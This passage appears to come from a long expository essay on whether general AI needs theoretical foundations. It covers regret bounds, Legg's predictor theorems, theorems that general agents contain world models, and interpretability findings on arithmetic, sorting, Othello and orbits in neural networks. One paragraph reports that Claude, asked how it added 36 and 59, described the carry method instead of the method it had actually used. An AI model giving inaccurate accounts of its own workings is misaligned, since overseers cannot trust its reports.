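They prove that no learner can keep its policy regret low in every possible world. For any action that the learner might choose first, with probability $p$, there is a possible world where that choice causes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does next, and any other first choice causes no later loss. If $p$ is one half, the learner's expected loss over 10,000 rounds is about 5,000. A different first action would have avoided this loss, but the learner's ordinary regret is zero.

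A learner can even lower its ordinary regret by making every option worse. If some action always makes all options equally bad in the next round, the learner can repeat it forever and never do worse than the alternatives. Arora and colleagues say that such an algorithm is only learning to make its competitors look bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural meaning when the other side adapts.

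The learner can remedy this if the effects of its choices are short-lived. It sticks with each choice for a batch of rounds, long enough for the effects of earlier choices to wear off, and treats the batch as a single round. This slows learning. When a method's ordinary regret grows as $T^{1/2}$, its policy regret with batching grows as $T^{2/3}$, which over 10,000 rounds is about 464 instead of 100, ignoring constants. But the learner now judges each policy by trying it for a while, as an employer does when hiring someone for a trial month.

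The remedy fails if the effects of the learner's actions last longer than any experiment it can run, or if a mistake is irreversible. The learner then has to predict how the world would respond to a policy it has never tried, which is the problem of counterfactual reasoning again. One of its heuristics might predict this correctly, but the selection rule can't identify that heuristic from the record, which contains only the world's responses to what the learner actually did.

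## What mathematics says a general agent must contain

Mathematicians have also assumed that a system predicts or acts well in a wide range of cases, and worked out what it must then contain. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a very general predictor has to be complicated, which fits the view that intelligence will be a large collection of parts. Later theorems show that a general agent has to contain a model of its world, which seems to fit the view that some kinds of reasoning can't be skipped.

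### Why a general predictor cannot be short

Putnam's argument shows that for every predictor a computer can run, there is a sequence of digits that defeats it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg asked how complicated that sequence needs to be. He measured the complexity of a sequence by the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and the complexity of a predictor by the length of the shortest program that implements it. A predictor "learns" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however much time and data it needs.

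A program that prints the defeating sequence consists of the predictor plus a few fixed instructions for reversing each guess. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the instructions take 50, the predictor gets every digit wrong on a sequence of complexity 1,050 bits or less.

The main theorem follows at once. Suppose a predictor $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$. Any sequence that defeats it must then have a complexity above $n$, yet a sequence barely more complex than $p$ itself defeats it. So

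$$K(p) \geq n - c,$$

where $K(p)$ is the complexity of the predictor and $c$ is the fixed cost of the extra instructions.

A simple predictor can learn some complicated sequences. For example, "always guess 0" learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if a million random digits come first. The task becomes difficult when one predictor must learn every sequence up to a given complexity.

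Legg also describes a predictor that is hardly longer than the theorem requires:

1. Count the programs of up to $n$ bits that go on printing digits forever, and store this number, $h$, in the predictor.
2. After seeing $k$ digits, run all programs of up to $n$ bits side by side until $h$ of them have each printed $k+1$ digits.
3. Discard those that disagree with the data. If the rest disagree about the next digit, follow the one that comes first in a fixed ordering of programs.

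The predictor needs $h$ to determine when to stop waiting for programs that will never print another digit. With it, the predictor eventually gets every sequence on the list right. For $n$ = 1,000, storing $h$ takes about 1,021 bits, and the remaining instructions have a fixed length.

### Predictors that nobody can certify

Although such predictors exist, Legg shows that for large enough $n$ it is impossible to prove, in any given consistent system of axioms, that a particular one works.

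A program could search all possible proofs for one showing that some particular predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million. If it finds one, it prints that predictor and stops. The program can be short, because it needs only the rules of proof and the number 1,000,000, which fits into 20 bits. If it takes 1,000 bits in all, a successful search would make those 1,000 bits a complete description of the predictor. But by the main theorem, the predictor has no description much shorter than a million bits. So the search never succeeds, and no such proof exists.

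Legg estimates that for reasonable systems of axioms the problem arises when $n$ is around 1,000. He concludes that beyond some point very general predictors have to be developed mainly by experiment. He extends this conclusion to agents that learn from reward, since they have to predict which actions will bring it.

### What accumulation gains from this

Legg's theorem shows that no page of code that a computer can run will eventually learn every pattern. Solomonoff induction can learn them all despite its short definition only because no computer can run it. The theorem does support the view that general intelligence needs a great deal of content, but less than it first seems to.

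The complexity that the theorem requires isn't the kind that Minsky or Lenat had in mind, partly because nearly all the bits in Legg's own predictor encode a single number, $h$. No short program can compute $h$ from $n$, because the whole predictor would then be short, which the theorem rules out. A million rules of thumb about weather, chess and other people would not help anyone find $h$.

The theorem also covers all sequences up to a given complexity, including many that our world is very unlikely to produce. Legg proves that the sequences that need a complicated predictor are extremely slow to compute. One short predictor learns every sequence that can be generated by a program that takes at most $2^n$ steps to print the $n$th digit, once $n$ is large enough. For the hundredth digit, that limit is about $10^{30}$ steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second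 about 40,000 years. The proof that this predictor works takes a couple of paragraphs, so the incompleteness result does not prevent us from certifying it.

The short predictor is too slow to use in practice, since guessing the digit after the hundredth could take more than $10^{60}$ steps. The main theorem concerns a predictor's length, but Legg notes that a similar theorem holds for time: a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given running time must take about that long to run. AIXI*tl* cannot consider hypotheses that take as long to run as it does, and the theorem implies that this is partly a problem for every predictor.

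Finally, a simple learner can become a complicated predictor by absorbing data. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can store 16 billion bits, however short its learning algorithm is. Legg's theorem applies to the trained network whether those bits came from a programmer or from training.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at enough goals with many steps must have an internal model of its surroundings. This limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model. By that argument, a robot that keeps looking and reacting would need no internal model, and a large enough set of reactions might then add up to general intelligence.

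The agent's world has a finite list of states. Each action in each state leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state and never chooses at random. A goal is a series of sub-goals, or a choice between several such series. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. To choose well, it has to compare the chance that some step of the repair will fail with the chance that it won't find an engineer.

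The proof recovers the probabilities from choices of this kind. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door 70% of the time, and an observer wants to learn that number without watching the door. The observer offers the robot two goals, and the robot's first move commits it to one of them. Both require the robot to push the closed door 20 times. One goal is for the door to open at most $r$ times, and the other is for it to open more than $r$ times.

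When $r$ is 13, the chance of "at most" is 39%, so a competent robot bets on "more". When $r$ is 14, the chance rises to 58%, so it bets on "at most". The observer can infer from the switch at 14 out of 20 that the probability is about 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the observer a full table of these probabilities, which Richens and colleagues call a world model.

Real agents make mistakes. Suppose that, for every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The observer's estimate $\hat{P}$ of a probability $P$ then satisfies

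$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.7 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals with up to 101 sub-goals and about 0.02 for up to 1,001. At 1,001 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.065 even for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate. Rare events are an exception, because an agent can do well even when the relative error in their probabilities is large.

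Short-sighted agents don't need a world model. A robot whose goals concern only the next step needs to know that pushing the door works better than kicking it, but not how often either works. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could work out even rough probabilities from such a robot's choices. Brooks may therefore be right about creatures that only react.

They also tried the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

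### How much model, and in what form

Several papers relax these conditions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average over the test goals, and lets it choose at random. It also shows that an agent that sees only part of its world can do well only if it remembers what it needs to make the predictions that the goals test. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to random choices and hidden states. It also shows that much simpler test goals are enough for agents that see everything and don't choose at random.

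Cifuentes finds it odd that his result covers a world in which every state looks the same, since an agent there could hardly be said to know its way around. The agent can still achieve the test goals by wandering at random after its first move, because it will eventually reach the door often enough. It has to think only once, to work out which of the two outcomes is more likely. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might be false if the agent also had to achieve the goals quickly.

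A more basic complaint comes from Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, who find the test goals unnatural. They ask instead how much an agent must know to be perfect at one ordinary task, such as collecting a particular reward. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, there are $5^{20}$ ways to assign an action to each state. If all such worlds are equally likely at the start, each assignment is the best one in an equal share of them. So finding out which is best provides

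$$20 \times \log_2 5 \approx 46 \text{ bits}$$

of information about the world. A complete description of that world needs 1,900 separate probabilities, so 46 bits is almost nothing. A perfect specialist can be nearly ignorant of its world. The full model becomes necessary only when one system has to handle many different goals.

An agent must "contain" a world model only in a weak sense, too. Nayebi calculates that the number of test goals the original proof needs is proportional to the length of the goals, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. For goals of length 50 in the small world above, the proof needs on the order of 100,000 tests. According to Cifuentes's analysis, a robot could pass them by looking up its first move in a table of 100,000 answers and then wandering. An observer could still recover the world model, because the table would hold the same information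 in another form.

The theorems are therefore consistent with both a compact planner and a huge collection of special rules. If the rules work well enough across enough different goals, they amount to a world model.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The world model in these theorems gives the results of the agent's own actions. It need not show which of two things that change together is the cause. Judea Pearl, who solved the puzzle of the burglar and the earthquake, sorts such questions into three levels, which a barometer can illustrate:

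1. Association: how likely is a storm, given that the needle is low?
2. Intervention: how likely is a storm if someone holds the needle down?
3. Counterfactual: this boat sailed and sank, but would it have survived if it had stayed in port?

Pearl holds that one can't answer questions at the higher levels using only records of what happened. Suppose that storms come on 20% of days, and that a barometer's needle is low on 90% of stormy days and 10% of calm ones. The chance of a storm on a day with a low needle is 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. If the weather moves the needle, holding the needle down leaves the chance of a storm at 20%. If the needle caused the weather, holding it down would raise the chance to 69%. Both accounts fit the records, so more records of the same kind would not help decide between them. Bareinboim and colleagues showed in 2022 that associations almost never settle every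 question about interventions.

People know which account is right, and an agent that has to cope with interference needs to know too. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent making good decisions under enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Their method resembles the one with the door.

Suppose an agent decides whether a boat should sail. Sailing is worth 10 points in calm weather and −10 in a storm, while staying in port is worth 0. The agent can't see the sky or the needle, but it knows that someone has held the needle down with probability $q$ and has otherwise conjured up a storm. If the weather moves the needle, sailing with the needle held down is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points on average. The boat should then sail when

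$$6q - 10(1-q) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } q > 0.625.$$

An observer who knows the points and sees the agent switch at 62.5% can work out the 20% chance of a storm. The agent switches at the same place if someone holds the needle up instead, so it treats the needle as having no effect on the weather. An agent that believed the needle caused storms would never let the boat sail with the needle held down. By testing one variable after another this way, an observer can reconstruct which variables affect which others, and how strongly. If the agent makes mistakes, the observer may miss the weakest links.

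This theorem applies only to an agent that can cope with changes to every variable that bears on its decision, although the agent may know what has changed. The proof also assumes that the decision doesn't affect those variables, which is true of someone predicting the weather but not of someone steering a ship. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this condition, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, does so.

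Their example of such an agent is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that did as well would need much the same knowledge.

### What action and text add

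The theorem supports Pearl's claim that causal knowledge is necessary, and Richens and Everitt point out that no training method can produce it from data that leave the causes undetermined. But an AI system's data can include much more than passive records.

An agent intervenes in the world when it acts. A robot that pushes doors finds out what pushing does, not just what tends to happen around open doors. Nayebi proves that if an agent's actions work as interventions, doing well on average over the test goals is enough to reveal the approximate effects of those actions.

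Text can also help, because it contains reports of other people's interventions. Someone who reads about a medical trial learns what happened when researchers gave a drug to a random half of the patients, without having to run the trial. Language models are trained on many such reports, as well as plain statements that smoking causes cancer. Although the models observe this text passively, it contains information about interventions, so learning from text doesn't seem to be limited to association. That doesn't guarantee that a model can apply the information to a new case. Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that language models got excellent scores on tests of causal reasoning, while researchers disputed whether they were really reasoning about causes.

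Neither kind of data fully settles the counterfactual level. Suppose half of all patients recover with a certain drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half. A trial would give the same results in both cases. But if a patient took the drug and recovered, she would have recovered anyway in the first case and stayed ill in the second. Nayebi proves that even perfect performance on the test goals doesn't settle counterfactual questions like this.

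The agent choosing between the five and the ten needs logical counterfactuals. The theorems about world models treat an agent's action as an input from outside the world, and they include no state that represents the machinery that chose it. They therefore give no reason to think that a general agent must have solved naturalized induction or the problem of logical counterfactuals.

### The agent's model and the builders' theory

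Richens and colleagues conclude from their result that people who want to build general AI can't avoid the problem of modelling the world, and they see this as a reason to design agents with explicit world models. The agent can't avoid the problem, but the theorem starts from an agent that already does well, however it came to do so. If training has produced such an agent, it has also produced the model, even if nobody designed one or knows where it is. Similarly, a child who speaks French has a command of French grammar, even if the parents can't state a single rule.

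The theorems imply that a system can't become general by accumulating heuristics unless it learns how its world works in the process, and that it can't learn more about that world than its experience allows.

The theorems may also help people who want builders to understand their systems. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a capable agent's world model and using it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. Their method recovers how the world works, which may differ from what the agent believes. It recovers the agent's beliefs only if the agent acts on them consistently, and the observer has to know the agent's goal in each test.

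The method also needs a complete list of the world's states. With a million states instead of 20, the number of test goals would rise from about 100,000 to about 250 trillion. Nobody has such a list for the world a language model deals with, so researchers who want to find its model of that world have to look inside the network.

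## What trained networks turn out to have learned

Researchers study how a network works by recording its neurons' outputs and then changing some of them. They can set a neuron's output to zero, or replace it with its output on another problem, and see whether the final answer changes. Addition is a good first example because a machine can do it with one short rule or a long list of special cases, as in Yudkowsky's parable.

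### A bag of heuristics

The best evidence for special cases comes from Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied four open language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters on problems such as 226 − 68. They found the parts that do arithmetic by replacing each part's output with its output from another problem. In Llama3-8B, the model they examined most closely, those parts alone reproduced 96% of the whole model's performance. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the 16 later layers were enough.

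Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the model's score for numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. No single neuron determines the answer, but many of them slightly raise the score for 158, which ends up with the highest score.

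Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that should depend on it fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memorised answers.

Further training did not appear to replace such rules with something better in Pythia-6.9B. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of the model that its developers had published from throughout its training. The final heuristics appeared gradually between step 23,000 and step 143,000. At every stage, switching off the 25 most relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero, so there was no sign of a second method behind the heuristics.

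However, the researchers defined the types themselves and counted a neuron as an example if it matched a pattern about 60% of the time. Other descriptions could also fit the same neurons.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied Llama3.1-8B and two models that Nikankin and colleagues had also used, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J (a model from 2021). On all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, Pythia-6.9B scored 77%, GPT-J 81% and Llama3.1-8B 98%.

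Each model represents a number partly as a position along a line and partly as positions on several circles. Counting upwards goes once round the first circle every 2 numbers, and once round the others every 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the circles with periods 10 and 100 give

$$\frac{36}{10} + \frac{59}{10} = 9.5 \text{ turns}, \qquad \frac{36}{100} + \frac{59}{100} = 0.95 \text{ turns}.$$

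Whole turns make no difference, so the rotation on the first circle ends halfway round, at the position for numbers ending in 5. The rotation on the second ends at 95. The second circle would be enough if the network were perfectly precise, but 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart on the first circle, so a small error matters much less there.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by replacing the models' internal states with points on a fitted helix, which preserved most of the information the models used to add. In GPT-J, 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When the researchers replaced those neurons' inputs with simple wave formulas, the model kept about three quarters of that performance.

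They did not find out how the network turns two helices into the helix for the sum. They suspect it uses the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y,$$

but could not isolate this step. They also allow that rotation may be one of several methods working together.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a more readable stand-in for its neurons, with 30 million "features" that often correspond to a recognisable idea. They traced which features activated which, and tested the results by changing the original model. Two calculations ran side by side:

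1. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for that pair of digits, like an entry in a memorised table. This activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. The later layers combined the two. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

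The approximate path was off by 3, but the last digit corrected the error. An error of more than 5 would have made 85 or 105 the closest match. The two paths are also consistent with the circles, since the circle with period 10 gives the last digit and the one with period 100 gives the rough size.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, and learns to add by a separate process. So Claude described how people add rather than the method it had used. This mistake matters little in practice, but naturalized induction requires, among other things, an accurate model of one's own workings.

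The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no obvious connection to arithmetic. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. A heuristic that covers only one pair of digits can therefore be useful in many situations.

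*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports even more reuse in Llama-3.1-8B. The model works out which month comes six months after August by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers copied the internal result of a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually gave the sum from the month question, such as 14, or occasionally that sum plus 100. Even when the model got the month wrong, as with twenty months after October, its internal result contained the correct sum in 63% of the tests.

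Lindsey and colleagues report that the tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes.

### Where the carry goes wrong

Longer sums show how an estimate differs from the schoolbook method. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the total from left to right, so it needs each carry before writing the digits that produce it.

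Consider 123 + 392 + 136. The hundreds column adds up to 5. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so together they contribute

$$\frac{14}{10} + \frac{11}{100} = 1.51$$

to the hundreds column. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit of the answer is 6 (the total is 651). Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal state varies smoothly with this quantity, and that mistakes tend to occur when it is close to a whole number. If the true value is 0.99, a small error can push the estimate above 1, and the digit comes out one too high. Someone carrying digits on paper has no such difficulty, because each carry is exactly 0, 1 or 2.

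Small networks can learn to carry properly. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained one on addition alone and checked its entire method, including rare cases, until they knew of no way it could fail. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small multiplication network that forms an explicit carry when its problems are written in a suitable format. The paper suggests that large language models have not learned a systematic carry because their training data never required one. This is plausible, since knowing a sum's approximate size and last digit is enough to answer the short sums typical of ordinary text.

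### When a general method replaces memory

Small networks trained on modular addition provided the first clear examples of training that ends in a general algorithm. Modular addition is how people add hours on a clock (nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock). Some networks get their training problems right early on but fail on new ones, then suddenly get the new ones right too after much more training. Ruthenis compared this late improvement, called "grokking", to the arrival of a general planner.

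In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one-layer networks had learned by the end of training. The networks placed numbers on circles and added their angles, which gave Kantamneni and Tegmark the idea for their account of language models. Another group soon found that some networks solve the same problem differently. They called the two methods "Clock" and "Pizza", and showed that details of a network's design affect which one it learns.

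*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) follows three two-layer networks through this process. A compact core that did the calculation formed just as the networks began to succeed on new problems. With much more training, and with the weights kept small, as is common practice, the core grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The method had become general, but the networks stored it more and more redundantly. A network may therefore contain a simple method even when its internals look messy.

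Whether a network learns a general method depends partly on how varied its training data is. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies small networks that predict sequences produced by random rules. A network can memorise the rules used in training and recognise which one produced a sequence, or it can count how often each item follows each other item and infer a rule that was not in its training data. The networks learned the second method only when the training data contained enough different rules.

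What a network learns also depends on how tightly the training examples constrain the answer. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), small networks learned chains of two logical operations, with some pairs left out of training. Accuracy was between 88% and 94% on the trained pairs, but ranged from 28% to 73% on four of the missing pairs. The hardest of the four began with an operation that removes the last binary digit. Several inputs then give the same output, so a rough shortcut can fit the training examples without being correct for the missing pair.

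### Two ways to sort a list

Chance can decide what a network learns, even when the data and design are the same. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer networks that differed only in their random starting weights to put lists of 16 numbers in order. Every network reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each network. Attention layers combine information from different positions in the list. Without the second one, some networks still got everything right, while the rest got almost nothing right.

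The networks that needed only one attention layer failed on longer lists, while those that used both layers sorted them almost perfectly. The main reason seems to be that a longer list from the same range has more numbers close together, and the one-layer solution is bad at telling close numbers apart. It can't sort a list of consecutive numbers such as 41 to 56, even at the length used in training.

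Training was very unlikely to reveal this. With 512 possible numbers, about one in $10^{27}$ random lists of 16 consists of consecutive numbers, and the networks trained on about 250 million lists. A test using random lists would have the same problem, and both kinds of network would get full marks.

The simpler solution is not always the general one, although the usual argument for short programs suggests it should be. For sorting, the more complicated solution was the general one, but when Gatmiry and colleagues trained similar networks to find the smallest number in a list, the simpler solution did better on longer lists. These networks are tiny, but the result is a reason not to judge how general a method is by how simple it looks.

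### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs flip to that player's colour. A written record of a game lists only the moves, so working out the current position requires tracking which discs have flipped.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network that learned from such lists to produce legal next moves without being shown a board. The researchers trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to read the position of every disc from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it did so with high accuracy. They could also edit that activity to represent a different board position, and in some cases Othello-GPT's moves changed to match.

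The first probes were fairly complicated, so they might have been partly working out the board themselves instead of just reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a much simpler probe was enough if it classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

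*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by researchers working with Nanda, examined how the network computes the position. In the network, which has eight layers and 25 million parameters, the researchers found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One example is "if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent". This rule is often wrong, and other rules in later layers correct it.

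The researchers also studied how the network computes the legal moves from the position. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal. In three of the layers, they found neurons that recognise about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly, with each neuron corresponding to one possible move. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has gone, which helps because corner squares are rarely playable early on. The network's top-ranked move is illegal about once in 10,000, whereas a short Othello program would never make an illegal move. Their best guess was that the network had only a collection of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also had a single algorithm.

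Commenters pointed out that the network's design limits the methods it can use. Replaying the game move by move, the obvious method, takes up to 60 consecutive steps, but the network has only eight layers. It has to do most of the work in parallel, and many local checks may be close to the best it can do.

The results about the board are compatible with those about the rules, since the network represents the position and seems to compute it using heuristics. Both findings also fit the theorem that a general agent must contain a world model.

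### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their paths. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and also applied to tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network could likewise go from predicting orbits to learning the law that explains them. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

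Then they gave it further training on a small set of examples in which the answer was the force on a planet. A network that already represented forces should have learned this easily, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also searched for the formula that best described its predictions about the strength of the force. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

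where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The formulas they recovered were nonsense, and each sample of solar systems gave a different one. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve the distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time.

The researchers found something similar in Othello. When they trained networks to output the board, the boards were often wrong. But the legal moves on those boards frequently matched the legal moves on the real board, so the networks had kept as much of the position as their original task required.

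In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) think the orbit experiment failed for more specific reasons. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 labels, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network was given.

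With 100 past positions of the planet, the network represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the forces less well, but with only two positions the result was reversed, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the forces. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they give the planet's speed and direction, and the force then determines where it goes next.

This weakens the claim that such networks can learn only a patchwork of rules, since Kepler's ellipses are a compact and accurate law within their range. But when the researchers reduced the network's view to two positions, they already knew what form Newton's law takes. The network with the longer view also made better predictions, so the task did not favour Newton's law. Sutton would prefer people to leave such knowledge out, but here a small amount of it determined which law the network learned.

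### How far the sceptical reading goes

*‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (Quanta Magazine, September 2025) concludes from results like these that current AI systems appear to learn many disconnected rules of thumb, some of which may contradict each other, instead of a coherent model of the world. Its main example is a network that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan. The network's performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, whereas anyone with an accurate map could have found a way round.

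*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) takes the opposite view of language, stating that today's models "do not rely purely on shallow heuristics". It discusses how a network learns to turn statements into questions. Given the statement "The dog that is barking can swim", a shallow rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and produces "Is the dog that barking can swim?" The correct rule depends on how the phrases fit inside each other, and gives "Can the dog that is barking swim?"

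Older networks learned the shallow rule, but when later researchers used the same training sentences with a training objective closer to that of language models, their networks learned the correct rule. Futrell and Mahowald also cite experiments in which researchers found grammatical structure inside language models and changed the output by altering that structure. They admit that the models sometimes analyse a sentence wrongly.

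Their evidence concerns grammar, so it doesn't rebut the Manhattan map example, but it counts against treating the map as typical of everything networks learn. Grammar may be an especially favourable case, because almost every sentence in the training data provides some evidence about it, whereas the training data for a network that learns city routes may include very few that avoid a closed street.

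### Are heuristics and algorithms exclusive?

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an online essay, argues that a neural network is just a bag of heuristics and that nothing more is needed. It defines a heuristic as a small, simple function learned from the data. Because later layers use the results of earlier ones, a network can combine its heuristics in ways that never occurred in training. But this definition covers nearly everything. For example, a chip that adds is made of components that each do one simple logical operation, and examining them one by one wouldn't reveal that the chip adds.

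The two accounts of GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B overlap for a similar reason. One can describe a neuron that responds to even numbers as a heuristic about even numbers or as part of the circle with period 2. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found fall into groups that each handle one period, so one can list 28 patterns or describe a single method in a sentence. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also notes that heuristics and exact calculation may coexist in one model.

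One commenter on the Othello report proposed that a collection of rules amounts to an algorithm if a short description can generate all of them, and added that the description should work for every size of problem. The second condition is needed because the list of sums in the parable follows from one short rule, yet covers only small numbers. A trained network has a fixed size, so in practice one has to test it on problems unlike those it trained on.

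Judged this way, the results vary by task. Claude's table entry for 6 and 9 works in journal references as well as in sums, and one kind of sorting network works on much longer lists. But Qwen's carries go wrong near whole numbers, and the Manhattan network failed when streets were closed. Training can therefore produce general algorithms that nobody wrote, as advocates of search expect. However, each of these algorithms does one job, and none is the general planner that Ruthenis describes or the single learning method that Cannell and Byrnes attribute to the brain.

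All these networks are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The modular-addition, sorting, orbit and original Othello networks each performed only one task, and the language models mostly have between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models might rely less on rough estimates, or might have more of them. Nikankin and colleagues found much the same heuristics in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but both models date from 2024.

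The verified addition network is the most encouraging case for anyone who wants builders to understand their machines. Quirke and colleagues did not design its method, but they understood it after training. However, they already knew what correct addition looks like and could compare the network with it case by case. Nobody has a comparable standard for how a machine should reason about its own hardware or about actions it will not take.

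## What systems built without the foundations can and cannot do

Developers have not waited for such a standard. If one of the three foundational problems were an obstacle to building capable machines, it should limit the systems of 2026 in some way. Logical uncertainty is the easiest of the three to check, because mathematics has many statements that nobody has proved or refuted.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

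On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published several hundred mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives most attention to a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

The conjecture concerns puzzles like this one. A map shows towns joined by roads, and each town must get one of 20 colours. Every road has a rule by which the colour at either end determines the colour at the other, such as "red here means blue there, and blue here means green there". If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find. You can choose a colour for one town, then follow the roads and use the rules to colour the rest. On a connected map, this takes at most 20 tries, one for each colour the first town could have.

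This method fails if a few rules have to be broken, because nobody knows which ones. According to the conjecture, with enough colours it is NP-hard to distinguish maps where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from maps where none obeys more than 1%. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as thousands of well-known puzzles for which nobody has a fast method. The percentages can be as close to 100 and 0 as one likes.

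The result also matters for problems that don't involve maps. Suppose someone wants to split a group into two teams so as to separate as many pairs of rivals as possible. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, and it has similar consequences for a range of other optimisation problems.

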